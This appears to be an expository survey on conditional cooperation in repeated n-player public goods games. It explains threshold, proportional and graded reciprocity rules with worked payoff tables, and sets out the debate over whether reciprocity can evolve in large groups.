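# Conditional Cooperation in Groups: Strategies That Respond to How Much the Whole Group Cooperates

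## The repeated public goods game and the strategies that respond to a group

Conditional cooperation means contributing to a shared good when the other members of a group contribute, and holding back when they do not. Evolutionary game theorists model populations in which higher-earning strategies spread, and ask whether a conditional strategy could spread and last. Experimental economists have volunteers play the same games for real money. Both fields rely mostly on the public goods game, which a group plays once or repeatedly.

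The game simplifies a common problem. In *Social Dilemmas*, Dawes (1980) described pollution alerts in Eugene, Oregon, when residents were urged to cycle or walk instead of driving. One car adds a negligible amount to the pollution residents breathe, so each of them does better by driving, but all are worse off when everyone drives than when everyone cycles. Dawes identified two properties that such cases share. Each person gets more by defecting (here, driving) than by cooperating, whatever the others do, and everyone gets more if all cooperate than if all defect.

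### A single round

The public goods game puts numbers on this. Each of n players either contributes a sum c or keeps it. The total then grows by a factor r, which is more than 1 and less than n, and all n players receive an equal share of the result, including those who gave nothing. Suppose that j of the other members contribute. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, give the payoffs as follows:

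- a contributor earns rc(j + 1)/n − c
- a defector earns rcj/n

Subtracting the contributor's payoff from the defector's shows that defecting earns c − rc/n more than contributing, however many others contribute. The ratio r/n is the marginal return, the amount a contributor gets back from each unit contributed. Since r is less than n, the marginal return is less than 1, so each unit contributed leaves the contributor poorer. The group as a whole gets back r units for each unit contributed, so each member earns rc − c if everyone contributes and nothing if nobody does.

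Take five players, with c = 10 and r = 3. The marginal return is 3/5, or 0.6.

| Other members who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contributor earns | −4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| A defector earns | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |

Defecting earns 4 more than cooperating in every column, so a player who cares only about his or her own earnings from this round should defect whatever the others do. Five such players earn 0 each, but they would earn 20 each if they all cooperated.

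The table has a second gap, which is easy to confuse with the gap of 4. In a group with four contributors and one defector, the defector earns 24 and each contributor, who has only three fellow contributors, earns 14. The defector is ahead by 10, which equals c, but would give up only 4 by switching to contributing. Dawes defined a social dilemma by what a player gains from switching. Hilbe and colleagues define it by defectors earning more than contributors in a mixed group, and also require that every player prefers the others to cooperate and that full cooperation earns each player more than full defection. When r lies between 1 and n, the public goods game meets both definitions.

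Experiments usually count the money that a defector keeps, which adds the same amount to both rows and changes nothing else. In the game that *Ripples in the pond* describes, each of four players had 50 tokens to donate or keep, with a marginal return of 0.6. Donors earned between 30 and 120 tokens, depending on what the others did, and keepers earned between 50 and 140. Keeping always earned a player 20 tokens more than donating. Dawes discussed a five-player "give some" game that is also a public goods game, with a flat payment of $8 added. Each player either keeps $8 or gives $3 to each of the other four. Everyone ends up with $12 if all give and $8 if all keep, but keeping always earns a player $8 more than giving. In public goods terms, each contribution is $11 and returns $3 to every member, including the giver.

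### Repetition

In most models of the repeated game, the same group plays an open-ended number of rounds, with a fixed continuation probability w that each round is followed by another. The group certainly plays the first round, plays the second with probability w, the third with probability w², and so on, so the expected number of rounds is 1 + w + w² + …, which equals 1/(1 − w). A w of 0.9 gives ten rounds on average. Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, mostly used 0.96, which gives 25. Because the chance of another round never changes, a player in round 20 can expect as many further rounds as a player in round 1, and nobody ever knows that the current round is the last.

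Repeating the game gives players a reason to cooperate only if some member's next move depends on what the group did before. If the other four members act the same way whatever a player does, contributing lowers that player's payoff by 4 in every round, or by 40 over ten rounds.

### Rules that respond to the group

A player with a fixed strategy always contributes or always defects, whatever the others do. A player with a reactive strategy bases each move on the previous round. In most of these models, players learn how many members contributed but not which ones, so a strategy can respond only to the number of contributors.

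The most studied rule is the threshold rule: contribute if at least k of the other members contributed last round, otherwise defect. Choi and Huhh (2021), in *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game*, set out the whole family, from k = 0 to k = n. The fixed strategies are its two ends. A player with k = 0 contributes whatever happens, and a player with k = n never contributes, because there are only n − 1 other members to count. In between, k measures strictness. A follower with k = n − 1 stops as soon as a single other member defects, and a follower with a lower k puts up with n − 1 − k defectors. (Some papers count the player as well as the others. In the model of Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, a threshold of five members means that a contributor needs four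 others.)

With two players and k = 1, the threshold rule is tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move. *Invasion, polymorphic equilibria and fixation of a mutant social allele* (2012) points out that players following the threshold rule need no record of who did what. They may not even need to count contributors if they stop contributing once it has left them with a net loss. With the payoffs above, that amounts to a threshold of one, since a contributor still makes a net gain if at least one other player contributes.

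Another natural way to extend tit-for-tat to groups is the proportional rule, under which a player contributes with a probability equal to the share of other members who contributed last round, j/(n − 1). If three of four others contributed, the probability is 3/4. Hilbe and colleagues, who call this proportional tit-for-tat, remark that it had received little attention compared with threshold rules and suggest that it may be the more natural generalization for large groups. A player could also vary the size of the contribution, giving three quarters of the full amount instead of giving all of it with probability 3/4. *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* compares such graded contributions with the usual all-or-nothing choice.

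Players who follow the all-or-none rule contribute only after a round in which everyone contributed or everyone defected. No threshold can produce this behaviour, because a threshold player who contributes after zero contributions would also contribute after any higher number. Pinheiro and colleagues included the rule by considering every possible deterministic response to the number of contributions in the previous round. In a group of five, that number ranges from 0 to 5, which gives six cases. Adding the opening move makes seven yes-or-no choices, so there are 2⁷ = 128 strategies. Under the all-or-none rule, players contribute after 0 or 5 contributions and defect after 1 to 4. With two players, the rule becomes win-stay-lose-shift, another well-known strategy from the two-person game.

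All of these rules need an opening move, since the first round has no earlier round to respond to. Dong, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conformity in Social Dilemmas*, define a strategy by its opening move and the influence of the others' previous choices. Looking back only one round is also a simplification. Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, constructed a strategy that depends on the last 2n − 1 rounds, or nine rounds for five players.

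### Four followers and one defector

The rules diverge once somebody refuses to cooperate. Suppose a group has one constant defector and four players who all follow the same rule and contribute in the first round. Whichever rule they follow, the defector earns 24 in that round and each follower earns 14.

With a threshold of four, each follower sees three contributions among the other four members. That is one too few, so all four followers defect in round two. From then on, each follower sees no contributions and never contributes again.

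With a threshold of three, the three contributions each follower sees are enough, so all four contributors keep contributing for as long as the game lasts. The defector collects 24 every round and contributes nothing.

Under the proportional rule, each follower sees three contributors among the four other members in round one and then contributes with probability 3/4, so the expected number of contributions in round two is three. If each follower contributes with probability x in one round, the expected share of contributors that a follower sees is 3x/4, because the defector is always one of the four others. Expected contributions therefore fall by a quarter each round: 4, 3, 2.25, 1.69 and so on. In an actual run, the number of contributions fluctuates, and cooperation ends permanently the first time all four followers defect in the same round.

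Under the all-or-none rule, the followers defect in round two because round one, with four contributions out of five, was not unanimous. Nobody contributes in round two, which is unanimous, so the followers contribute again in round three. The group alternates between four contributions and none.

These are the expected totals with w = 0.9, or ten rounds on average. If the fifth player also contributed in every round, each of the five members would earn 200 under any of these rules.

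| Rule of the four followers | Contributions by round | Defector's total | Each follower's total | Contributing throughout beats defecting throughout if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of four | 4, 0, 0, 0 … | 24 | 14 | 1/6 |
| Threshold of three | 4, 4, 4, 4 … | 240 | 140 | no value |
| Proportional | 4, 3, 2.25, 1.69 … | 74 | 43 | 4/9 |
| All-or-none | 4, 0, 4, 0 … | 126 | 74 | 1/5 |

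The last column is from the fifth player's point of view. Against the strict threshold, defecting earns 24 once and then nothing, while contributing earns 20 in every round, for an expected total of 20/(1 − w). Contributing therefore earns more when w exceeds 1/6. Choi and Huhh derive the general condition, which in terms of r and n is w > (n − r)/(r(n − 1)). The proportional rule requires a longer expected future because its followers withdraw slowly. Against a threshold of three, no expected future is long enough to make contributing the better choice, because a lone defector loses nothing.

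In this group, however, the lenient followers earn 140 each and the strict ones 14. Strictness discourages the fifth player from defecting, which leniency encourages, but strict followers give up nearly everything they could have earned alongside a defector. This tradeoff is central to the debate over whether threshold rules can spread at all.

The all-or-none rule seems a poor choice here, because its followers keep contributing every other round even though the fifth player will never cooperate. It works better if the fifth player is also a follower who defected once by accident. Nobody contributes in the next round, and then all five contribute again. Under a threshold of four, the same accident ends cooperation permanently. Pinheiro and colleagues attribute the rule's success in their evolutionary simulations to this quick recovery.

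### What changes between a pair and a group

Tit-for-tat works between two people because only the partner who defected suffers when the other stops cooperating. In a group of five with the payoffs above, a follower who withholds a contribution reduces the payoff of each of the other four members by 6. If one of them is a defector and three are fellow contributors, the defector loses 6 and the contributors lose 18 between them. The contributors see only that the count has dropped, so they cannot tell retaliation from free riding, and under their own rules they may stop contributing too.

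Dawes listed three features that make the repeated two-person game a poor guide to larger dilemmas. With two players, the harm from a defection falls entirely on the partner, whereas in a group it is spread among the members. Each player in a pair also knows exactly what the other did, while a defector in a group can go unidentified. Finally, each player in a pair can directly reward or punish the other with the next move, which Dawes called "total reinforcement control." Members of a group of three or four still have some of this control, but it is weaker. Dawes thought these differences were large enough to leave two-person experiments out of the review.

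How much one member can influence the others depends on the rule they follow. Under the proportional rule, one player's defection lowers each other member's chance of contributing next round by 1/(n − 1). The drop is 1 in a pair, 1/4 in a group of five and about 0.01 in a group of a hundred. Whatever its size, the group loses one expected contribution next round. But the defector bears only a share of that loss, equal to the marginal return r/n times c. If r stays at 3 while the group grows from five members to a hundred, this share falls from 0.6c to 0.03c. If r/n stays constant, the share does not fall. Claims about "large groups" can therefore mean different things, depending on whether the modeller or experimenter holds r or r/n fixed.

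Threshold rules distribute influence much less evenly. One follower more or fewer makes no difference in most groups, except right at the threshold, where it determines whether the followers keep cooperating. Boyd and colleagues describe a sharp kink in the payoffs there. In the five-player example with a threshold of three and ten expected rounds, replacing one of the four followers with a second defector cuts each remaining follower's total payoff from 140 to 8.

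Payoffs alone may not explain why larger groups cooperate less. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, varied the number of players while keeping the payoffs for full cooperation, full defection and a lone deviation constant. Cooperation still fell as groups grew, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about what the others would do.

### Two senses of conditional cooperation

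So far, this section has treated conditional cooperation as a strategy in which a player contributes after others do in order to keep later contributions coming. This is worthwhile only if later rounds are likely. When w is zero, the last column of the table rules out contributing under every rule. In a single game, a player who cares only about earnings has no reason to match others' contributions, even if certain that everyone else will contribute, because contributing earns 20 and defecting earns 24.

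People may match others anyway. Morsky and Akçay (2021), in *False beliefs can bootstrap cooperative communities through social norms*, treat conditional cooperation as a norm that people have internalized, so they cooperate if they believe that others are cooperating. In their model, a player gets the material payoff from the public good plus a "warm glow" from living up to the norm, or guilt from falling short of it. The strength of these feelings depends on how much the player thinks others cooperate. In the five-player game, a player for whom the feelings are worth more than 4 contributes even when there is no second round and nobody to influence.

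This model also has thresholds, in that each person joins in when he or she perceives cooperation to be above a certain level. This threshold comes from the person's feelings and applies to what he or she believes others are doing now, whereas k in a threshold rule is part of a plan and applies to what the others did in the previous round. A willingness to match others doesn't guarantee that anybody contributes. In Morsky and Akçay's basic version, before they add false beliefs, a community whose thresholds average 50 percent can settle at either high or low cooperation. If the average is 70 percent, only low cooperation is stable.

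Researchers use the terms *reciprocator* and *conditional cooperator* inconsistently. Choi and Huhh, for instance, call players who follow their threshold rules conditional cooperators. It is clearer to use *reciprocator* for a player in a model who uses a reactive strategy that rewards cooperation, and *conditional cooperator* for a person in an experiment who contributes more when others contribute more.

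Perhaps people spent so much of their evolutionary past in repeated interactions that they still match others' contributions in single games, where doing so no longer benefits them. *Super-Additive Cooperation* calls this hypothesis "prominent but paradoxical" and challenges it, arguing that repeated interaction does not reliably support the evolution of cooperation when players can vary how much they give.

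In a repeated game, a person who gives more after the group gives more could be protecting future income or could dislike giving less than everyone else. These motives are hard to tell apart by watching. Experimenters separate them by using a single game, where there is no future income to protect, and asking people, with money at stake, what they would contribute at each possible level of giving by the others.

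## The view that reciprocity breaks down in large groups

According to the pessimistic view of group reciprocity, the tradeoff between strict and lenient thresholds worsens as groups grow, until no threshold rule is likely to spread. Joshi (1987), in *Evolution of cooperation by reciprocation within structured demes*, and Boyd and Richerson (1988), in *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups*, made this case. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, summarized the second paper as finding that natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless the members are very closely related. In groups of 100 or 1,000, they wrote, cooperation is "virtually impossible to evolve or maintain" with reciprocity and kinship alone.

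The political theorist Michael Taylor had already used the threshold rule in the 1970s, and again in the 1980s, to ask whether people need a state to make them cooperate. In *The Possibility of Cooperation*, he treats the problem as a repeated n-person dilemma in which each player picks a strategy for the whole series of rounds. If everyone else uses the strictest threshold and players care enough about future rounds, nobody gains by defecting. A subgroup can also cooperate while the rest defect if it is only just large enough, because each member then knows that one withdrawal would end cooperation. But everyone would rather be outside such a subgroup than in it, so players may hold out in the hope that others will form it, as in the game of Chicken.

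Joshi, like Boyd and Richerson, asked whether a threshold rule could become common in a population that started out with defectors. In Joshi's model, a very large population splits at random into new groups in each generation. Individuals inherit either constant defection or a threshold rule, whereas Taylor's players choose their strategies. They play the repeated game and leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs.

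### When a reciprocator earns more than a defector

Suppose all the reciprocators in a population share the threshold k, and j of a player's n − 1 fellow group members are reciprocators. Whether the player does better as a reciprocator or a defector depends on how j compares with k.

- If j is less than k, the reciprocators stop after the first round in either case. A player who reciprocates contributes once for nothing and ends up c(1 − r/n) behind.
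- If j is greater than k, the others keep contributing whatever this player does. Reciprocating costs c(1 − r/n) in every round, or c(1 − r/n)/(1 − w) over the game.
- If j equals k, the others keep contributing only if this player does too. Reciprocating earns a full game of cooperation, and defecting earns one round of free riding.

So reciprocators can come out ahead only in groups where cooperation hangs on a single player. In the five-player game with a threshold of three and w = 0.9, reciprocating loses 4 when there are too few other reciprocators and 40 when there are more than enough. It gains 122 when there are exactly three. (Graded contributions would smooth out these jumps.)

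The next table weights the three cases by how often random grouping produces them, again for five players with r = 3 and w = 0.9.

| Threshold | Reciprocators earn more than defectors when their share of the population is | Their share then settles at | Groups in which cooperation lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 0% | none |
| 2 | between 11% and 63% | 63% | 74% |
| 3 | between 22% and 92% | 92% | 95% |
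| 4 | above 39% | 100% | all |

The lower figure in each range is the critical share. Reciprocators die out below it because they are too often in groups that fail. Above it they spread, but under the lenient thresholds they eventually become so common that defectors can exploit many groups, and the two types then coexist in a stable mix.

Joshi found the same pattern with slightly different payoffs, where each player receives the average of what they would get from two-person games against every other member. Only the strictest rule could eliminate defectors. The others could at best coexist with them, and none of the rules could spread from a few individuals. Leniency lowered the critical share in many cases, sometimes by a lot. In one example, with groups of five and an average of five rounds, reciprocators who required one other contributor needed to make up 5 percent of the population,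 while those who required all four needed to make up 55 percent.

This suggests that a lenient rule could get around the problem by establishing itself first and making it easier for stricter rules to spread. Joshi tested the idea in groups of three and four. When the probability of another round was constant, no stricter rule could invade the mix of lenient reciprocators and defectors. When every game instead lasted a fixed number of rounds unknown to the players, successively stricter rules could sometimes take over and eliminate the defectors, but Joshi stressed that this happened only in an extremely small range of payoffs.

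Lenient rules do worse in larger groups because a smaller share of those groups contain exactly the right number of reciprocators. For a rule that requires half of the other members to contribute, Joshi calculated that, even at the most favourable mix of strategies, exactly half of the others are reciprocators in 31 percent of groups with six other members, 27 percent with eight and 25 percent with ten. In all the remaining groups, a reciprocator does worse than a defector would. The range of payoffs at which such a rule can survive therefore shrinks as the group grows, even though the required proportion stays the same.

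### The strictest threshold

With k = n − 1, reciprocators keep contributing only if everyone else contributed. A lone defector among them earns rc(n − 1)/n once, while reciprocating would earn the same player (r − 1)c/(1 − w) over the game. Reciprocating is therefore at least as good as defecting if w ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1)), which is Choi and Huhh's condition. Experimenters have since tested a similar formula in the laboratory.

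Large groups can meet this condition. If r stays at 2, the required w rises from 1/3 in a group of four towards a limit of 1/2 as the group grows. If r/n stays constant, the required w falls towards zero. Because everyone stops contributing after one defection, a defector in a group of forty loses all the others' cooperation, just as in a pair. In Joshi's version, too, group size does not affect whether the strictest rule can resist defectors once everyone follows it.

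Becoming universal is the hard part. Let p be the share of reciprocators in the population. In the first round, a reciprocator earns c(1 − r/n) less than a defector facing the same group would earn. Later rounds bring a reciprocator something only if all n − 1 other members are reciprocators, which has probability pⁿ⁻¹ under random grouping. The expected number of rounds after the first is w/(1 − w), and each of them is worth (r − 1)c. Defectors never earn anything after the first round, because no group that includes one of them keeps cooperating. Reciprocators therefore do better when

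pⁿ⁻¹ × (r − 1)w/(1 − w) > 1 − r/n.

Solving for p gives the critical share:

p* = [(1 − r/n)(1 − w)/((r − 1)w)]^(1/(n − 1))

The next table compares the two conditions for three group sizes. The critical shares assume w = 0.9.

| Group size | Lowest stable w, r/n = 0.5 | Critical share, r/n = 0.5 | Lowest stable w, r = 2 | Critical share, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
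| 10 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

With r/n fixed at 0.5, the strictest rule becomes easier to sustain but much harder to establish as the group grows. In a population split evenly between reciprocators and defectors, a reciprocator in a group of four has a one in eight chance of meeting only other reciprocators. In a group of forty, the chance is about one in 550 billion. No realistic reward makes up for a chance that small, so the strict rule is advantageous only when a very large share of the population reciprocates.

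Making the game longer lowers the critical share only a little, because the formula takes the (n − 1)th root of everything else. For forty players and r = 2, raising the expected length from 10 rounds to 1,000 lowers the critical share from 94 to 84 percent.

Henrich and Boyd's phrase "evolve or maintain" does not distinguish between these two conditions. A strict rule that everyone follows resists a lone defector in a large group. But with forty players and r = 2, the rule collapses if defectors ever exceed 6 percent of the population, so it is stable only in a weak sense. The calculation also assumes that nobody ever defects by accident, though any of the forty players might.

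### Which quantity stays fixed

Whether to fix r or r/n depends on the kind of good the group produces. If members take turns watching for danger, one person's warning may be worth as much to each listener in a group of forty as in a group of four. In that case r/n is constant and the total benefit r grows with the group. If members pool food, each contribution has to feed more people as the group grows, so r stays the same and each person's share shrinks. Most real goods probably lie between these two cases.

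The pessimistic calculations mostly use the harsher assumption. Joshi's payoffs for full cooperation, full defection and lone defection are the same at every group size, which is close to holding r fixed. Boyd and colleagues, whose later model of hunter-gatherer groups is discussed below, also compared groups of 10 and 40 at the same ratio of total benefit to cost.

The assumption matters most for lenient thresholds. With forty players, r = 2 and w = 0.9, contributors break even only when half the group contributes, so a rule that accepts less than that loses money even when it succeeds. Applying the three cases above to every threshold shows that only two can survive. Reciprocators who demand contributions from all 39 others need to make up 94 percent of the population. Those who tolerate a single defector need 93 percent, and their share settles at 96 percent. Reciprocators who tolerate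 two defectors earn less than defectors at every possible share, so reciprocity survives here only if it is strict and nearly everyone already practises it.

If r/n is 0.5 instead, so that r is 20 for the same group size, reciprocators who require only three other contributors begin to spread once they make up about 3 percent of the population and stop spreading at about 8 percent. Cooperation then lasts in a little over a third of groups, typically with four to six of the forty members contributing. So a high enough return can make cooperation easy to start in large groups, although most members still free ride under the rule that starts it.

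### Reciprocators who find each other

All of these figures assume random grouping, which Joshi called biologically unrealistic. If reciprocators meet one another more often than by chance, the critical share falls. This can happen without reciprocators recognizing one another. When most individuals stay in the group they were born into, group members tend to share ancestors and therefore inherited strategies. Biologists measure this similarity by relatedness, R. When reciprocators are rare in the population, R is roughly the chance that another member of a reciprocator's group is also a reciprocator.

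Boyd and Richerson had allowed for relatedness and still found little hope for reciprocity in large groups. According to Boyd and colleagues, the earlier calculation assumed that each group member had the same independent chance of being a reciprocator's relative. But if one group member shares an ancestor with a reciprocator, the others are more likely to share that ancestor too.

Clumping has little effect on the average group, but it makes the exceptional groups on which a threshold rule depends much more likely. Suppose a rare reciprocator needs 15 others in a group of forty with a relatedness of 0.07. If group members are drawn independently, the chance of finding that many is about one in 40 million. Under the clumped distribution that Boyd and colleagues derive, it is about one in 200. The average number of fellow reciprocators is 2.7 in both cases.

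Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2013), in *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow*, used this fatter tail to correct the earlier prediction that reciprocity could not spread when rare in large groups. They found that it could spread even when around ten migrants entered each group per generation. According to a review they quote, selection between groups could work only with less than one successful migrant per two populations.

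Schonmann and Boyd (2016) turned this into a formula in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*. Let θ be the fraction of the whole group, including the player, that has to contribute for cooperation to continue. In very large groups, a rare reciprocator has probability (1 − θ)^(1/R − 1) of belonging to a group that meets the threshold. With R = 0.07 and θ = 0.2, that is about one chance in 19. For every group that succeeds, there are about 18 in which the reciprocator contributes once and gets nothing back, so the successful game has to last long enough to make up for those losses.

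The required number of rounds is therefore the odds against success, multiplied by the ratio of the loss in a failed group to the gain per round at the threshold. When loss and gain are about equal, the odds are the answer. Schonmann and Boyd give these examples:

| Relatedness | Share of the group that must contribute | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 174 |
| 0.04 | 10% | 12 |
| 0.07 | 20% | 18 |
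| 0.07 | 40% | 887 |
| 0.07 | 50% | 10,015 |
| 0.10 | 65% | 12,686 |

Doubling relatedness from 0.02 to 0.04 cuts the number of rounds required from 174 to 12, while raising the threshold from 20 to 50 percent multiplies it by more than 500. An earlier draft by Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), under the same title, solves for the required relatedness instead. When the threshold θ is small and the game is long, this is roughly θ divided by the natural logarithm of the number of rounds. With a 10 percent threshold and 100 rounds, the required relatedness is about 0.02. As θ approaches 1, so does the required relatedness, which would mean groups of nearly identical individuals.

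The formula uses approximations, but its predictions were fairly close to the simulation results. Schonmann and Boyd simulated 100,000 groups in which reciprocators started at one in a thousand. In one case the formula predicted that they would need 9 rounds, and the simulation gave 7.7. In another it predicted 25, and the simulation gave 30. The largest error in their list was a case where the formula predicted 31 rounds and the simulation gave 43.

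Group size does not appear explicitly in the formula, but it affects the result through relatedness. In the simplest model of groups linked by migration, relatedness is about 1/(1 + 2nm), where n is group size and m is the fraction of migrants in each generation. With 5 percent migration, relatedness is 0.33 in groups of 20, 0.09 in groups of 100 and 0.02 in groups of 500. Larger groups are therefore limited to lower thresholds.

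Whether reciprocity could have spread during human evolution depends heavily on how closely related group members were, which researchers dispute. Boyd and colleagues cite two genetic estimates of relatedness within the language and culture groups of foragers, about 0.01 and about 0.07. They modelled bands of 10 and 40 people drawn at random from such groups. In bands of 10 where three contributors sufficed, reciprocators could spread even at fairly low relatedness if people interacted more than about 100 times, which they considered reasonable for food sharing and less so for warfare. In bands of 40 where ten contributors were needed, reciprocators could spread under plausible conditions at the high estimate but not at the low one. When 80 percent of the band had to contribute, reciprocators could spread in bands of 10 only if relatedness was at the top of the range and interactions were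 numerous. In bands of 40 they needed an implausible number of interactions.

Boyd and colleagues describe even these results as a best case for reciprocity. The results assume that a cooperative group can turn its success into extra descendants. If the group's territory is already full, its members mostly compete with one another and the advantage disappears. In two of Schonmann and Boyd's simulations with almost the same relatedness (about 0.11) and threshold, the number of rounds needed rose from about 8 to about 230 when local crowding limited growth more strongly.

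Schonmann and Boyd concede that the thresholds that let reciprocators spread from rarity also leave most people not contributing. They compare the result to American public radio, which a small fraction of listeners pay for. They contrast it with warfare among the Turkana, East African herders among whom virtually all men fight although no formal authority compels them. A low threshold cannot explain that level of participation, and a high one could hardly have evolved from rarity. They think punishment is the better explanation, because a few punishers can induce everyone else to contribute. Their correction supports reciprocity as a way for some cooperation to begin in large groups, but they agree with the pessimists that it probably does not explain near-universal cooperation.

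### Luck in finite populations

Joshi pointed out another simplification, the assumption of an infinite population, in which the share of reciprocators never drifts by chance. Reciprocators who start below the critical share can therefore never cross it, but in a finite population they sometimes can. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* showed this for two-player games, where a single tit-for-tat player can be more likely to take over a population of defectors than a neutral mutant would be. Kurokawa and Ihara (2009) extended the analysis to groups in *Emergence of cooperation in public goods games*.

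A mutation that has no effect on payoffs has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over a population of N individuals by luck. Selection favours reciprocators, in this sense, if a single reciprocator has a better chance than that. When payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction and the population is large, the test is whether the reciprocators' advantage is positive on average over every share p of the population they could make up, from 0 to 1, weighted by 1 − p. Low shares get more weight because every invasion has to pass through them and many never get further.

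For the strictest threshold, the advantage is pⁿ⁻¹(r − 1)w/(1 − w) − (1 − r/n), in units of c. Its weighted average is positive when

(r − 1)w/(1 − w) > (1 − r/n) × n(n + 1)/2.

In terms of the critical share, p* has to be below [2/(n(n + 1))]^(1/(n − 1)). For two players this limit is one third.

| Group size | Highest critical share that passes | Expected rounds needed, r/n = 0.5 | Expected rounds needed, r = 2 |
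|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.46 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 8 | 45 |
| 40 | 0.84 | 23 | 780 |

A critical share above one half thus no longer means that a group fails the test. With ten expected rounds and r/n at 0.5, groups of ten have a critical share of 0.62 and just pass. Groups of forty, at 0.86, just fail, but would pass if the game lasted 23 rounds. With r fixed at 2, groups of ten need 45 rounds to pass and groups of forty need 780. The finite-population reply is therefore strong for goods that keep their value to each member in a large group, but weak for goods that members have to divide.

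Even if this argument is right, cooperation is still hard to start. Reciprocators below the critical share still lose ground on average. Passing the test means only that a lone reciprocator is more likely to take over the population than a neutral mutation, which fails 9,999 times out of 10,000 in a population of 10,000. The argument also holds only if selection is weak. If defectors' higher earnings give them many more offspring, they will almost always eliminate a few strict reciprocators long before luck can carry the reciprocators to 60 percent of the population.

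### Thresholds that evolve

The models so far mostly show how well a fixed threshold performs. Van Segbroeck, Pacheco and colleagues (2012) treated the threshold as each player's own judgement of what counts as a fair outcome for the group. In their repeated n-person dilemma, reciprocity towards the group made cooperation possible, and the level of fairness that emerged depended on the payoffs.

The five-player table shows why an intermediate threshold can favour cooperation most. Reciprocators who require one other contributor never spread. Those who require all four others spread only after reaching 39 percent of the population. Those who require three need to reach only 22 percent, and they still sustain cooperation in 95 percent of groups. The best threshold depends on the return on contributions. In the group of forty, only reciprocators who require nearly everyone to contribute survive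 at r = 2, while those with a threshold of three start spreading easily at r = 20.

But an intermediate threshold does not remove defectors permanently. Van Segbroeck and colleagues describe populations in which reciprocators spread only after reaching a certain share, then coexist with defectors and go through cycles of cooperation and defection. Joshi's model suggests one way a cooperative phase could end, even after a strict rule has prevailed. Once no defectors remain, strict reciprocators, lenient reciprocators and unconditional contributors behave identically and earn the same payoff. The more tolerant strategies can then become common by chance, and defectors can again exploit a population with enough of them.

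## The view that graded responses keep reciprocity alive

Under a threshold rule, one missing contribution can end cooperation or make no difference. Most people who share a cost have options in between, such as giving a little less when others give less. In *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, Takezawa and Price (2010) argued that earlier models had underestimated reciprocity by leaving those options out. When they let reciprocators vary their contributions continuously, they found that a much wider range of starting populations led to cooperation.

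### Contributions that rise with the others' average

In their model, reciprocators keep adjusting their contributions based on the other members' average contribution. Takezawa, in a talk also titled *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, said that this one change makes cooperation more likely to evolve even in randomly formed groups of more than a hundred.

Suppose reciprocators contribute the full c in the first round and then give exactly the average of the others' last contributions. If four of them share a group with a defector, their contributions fall by a quarter each round, as they do on average under the proportional rule. The reciprocators still gain something from one another, while the defector gradually loses the benefit of their contributions.

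In a large group, one player barely affects any other member, but there are many members to affect. If a share q of the others are reciprocators, one extra unit from a player leads them to give about q more units between them in the next round, q² in the round after that, and so on. Weighted by the chance that each round takes place, the extra contributions add up to wq/(1 − wq). The player gets back r/n of this sum, and the original unit cost 1 − r/n. Reciprocating therefore earns more than defecting if

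q > (1 − r/n)/w.

Group size matters here only through r/n, whereas the strictest threshold also requires a group without a single defector.

The next table compares the critical shares for the two rules, again with w = 0.9 and random grouping.

| Group size | Strictest threshold, r/n = 0.5 | Graded, r/n = 0.5 | Strictest threshold, r = 2 | Graded, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
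| 10 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 40 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.94 | never spreads |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.98 | never spreads |

With r/n fixed at 0.5, the critical share for graded reciprocators levels off at about 56 percent as the group grows. With r fixed at 2, graded responses make things worse. In a group of forty, a player gets back only a twentieth of any later contributions that their gift prompts, which is too little to recover the gift within ten rounds. Dong and colleagues derive the expected number of rounds that full matching needs to hold off less cooperative strategies: (n² − 2n + r)/((r − 1)n). For forty players and r = 2, this is 38 rounds, whereas the strictest threshold needs only two. The case for graded responses therefore applies to goods that keep most of their value to each member as the group grows.

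Takezawa and Price likewise found that the range of favourable starting points widens as the marginal return rises. But they were much less hopeful about graded reciprocators who start out rare, concluding that these could realistically invade a population of defectors only when the marginal return is close to its maximum. The formula above gives a critical share of 11 percent when r/n is 0.9 and about 1 percent when it is 0.99, but at 0.99 a contributor gets back almost the whole contribution, so there is hardly a dilemma left. Takezawa and Price also wrote that in large groups, graded reciprocity evolves more easily than the all-or-nothing kind "only under unusual circumstances."

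Assortment helps graded reciprocators much more than all-or-nothing ones, according to the same paper. This makes sense because each additional reciprocator prolongs cooperation under a graded rule, whereas under the strictest threshold an additional reciprocator makes no difference unless it replaces the last defector.

A population that reaches full cooperation may not stay there. In Dong and colleagues' model, players differ in their opening contribution and in their responsiveness, which is how far they move each round from their own last contribution towards the others' average. With groups of four, r = 1.6 and ten expected rounds, opening contributions rise over the generations if responsiveness is above 1/3 and fall if it is below. But when everybody gives the full amount, responsiveness has no effect on anyone's payoff, so it can drift below 1/3. Giving less then becomes profitable.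 In their simulations of 100 players, the population swung back and forth between full contributions and none.

### What the proportional rule guarantees

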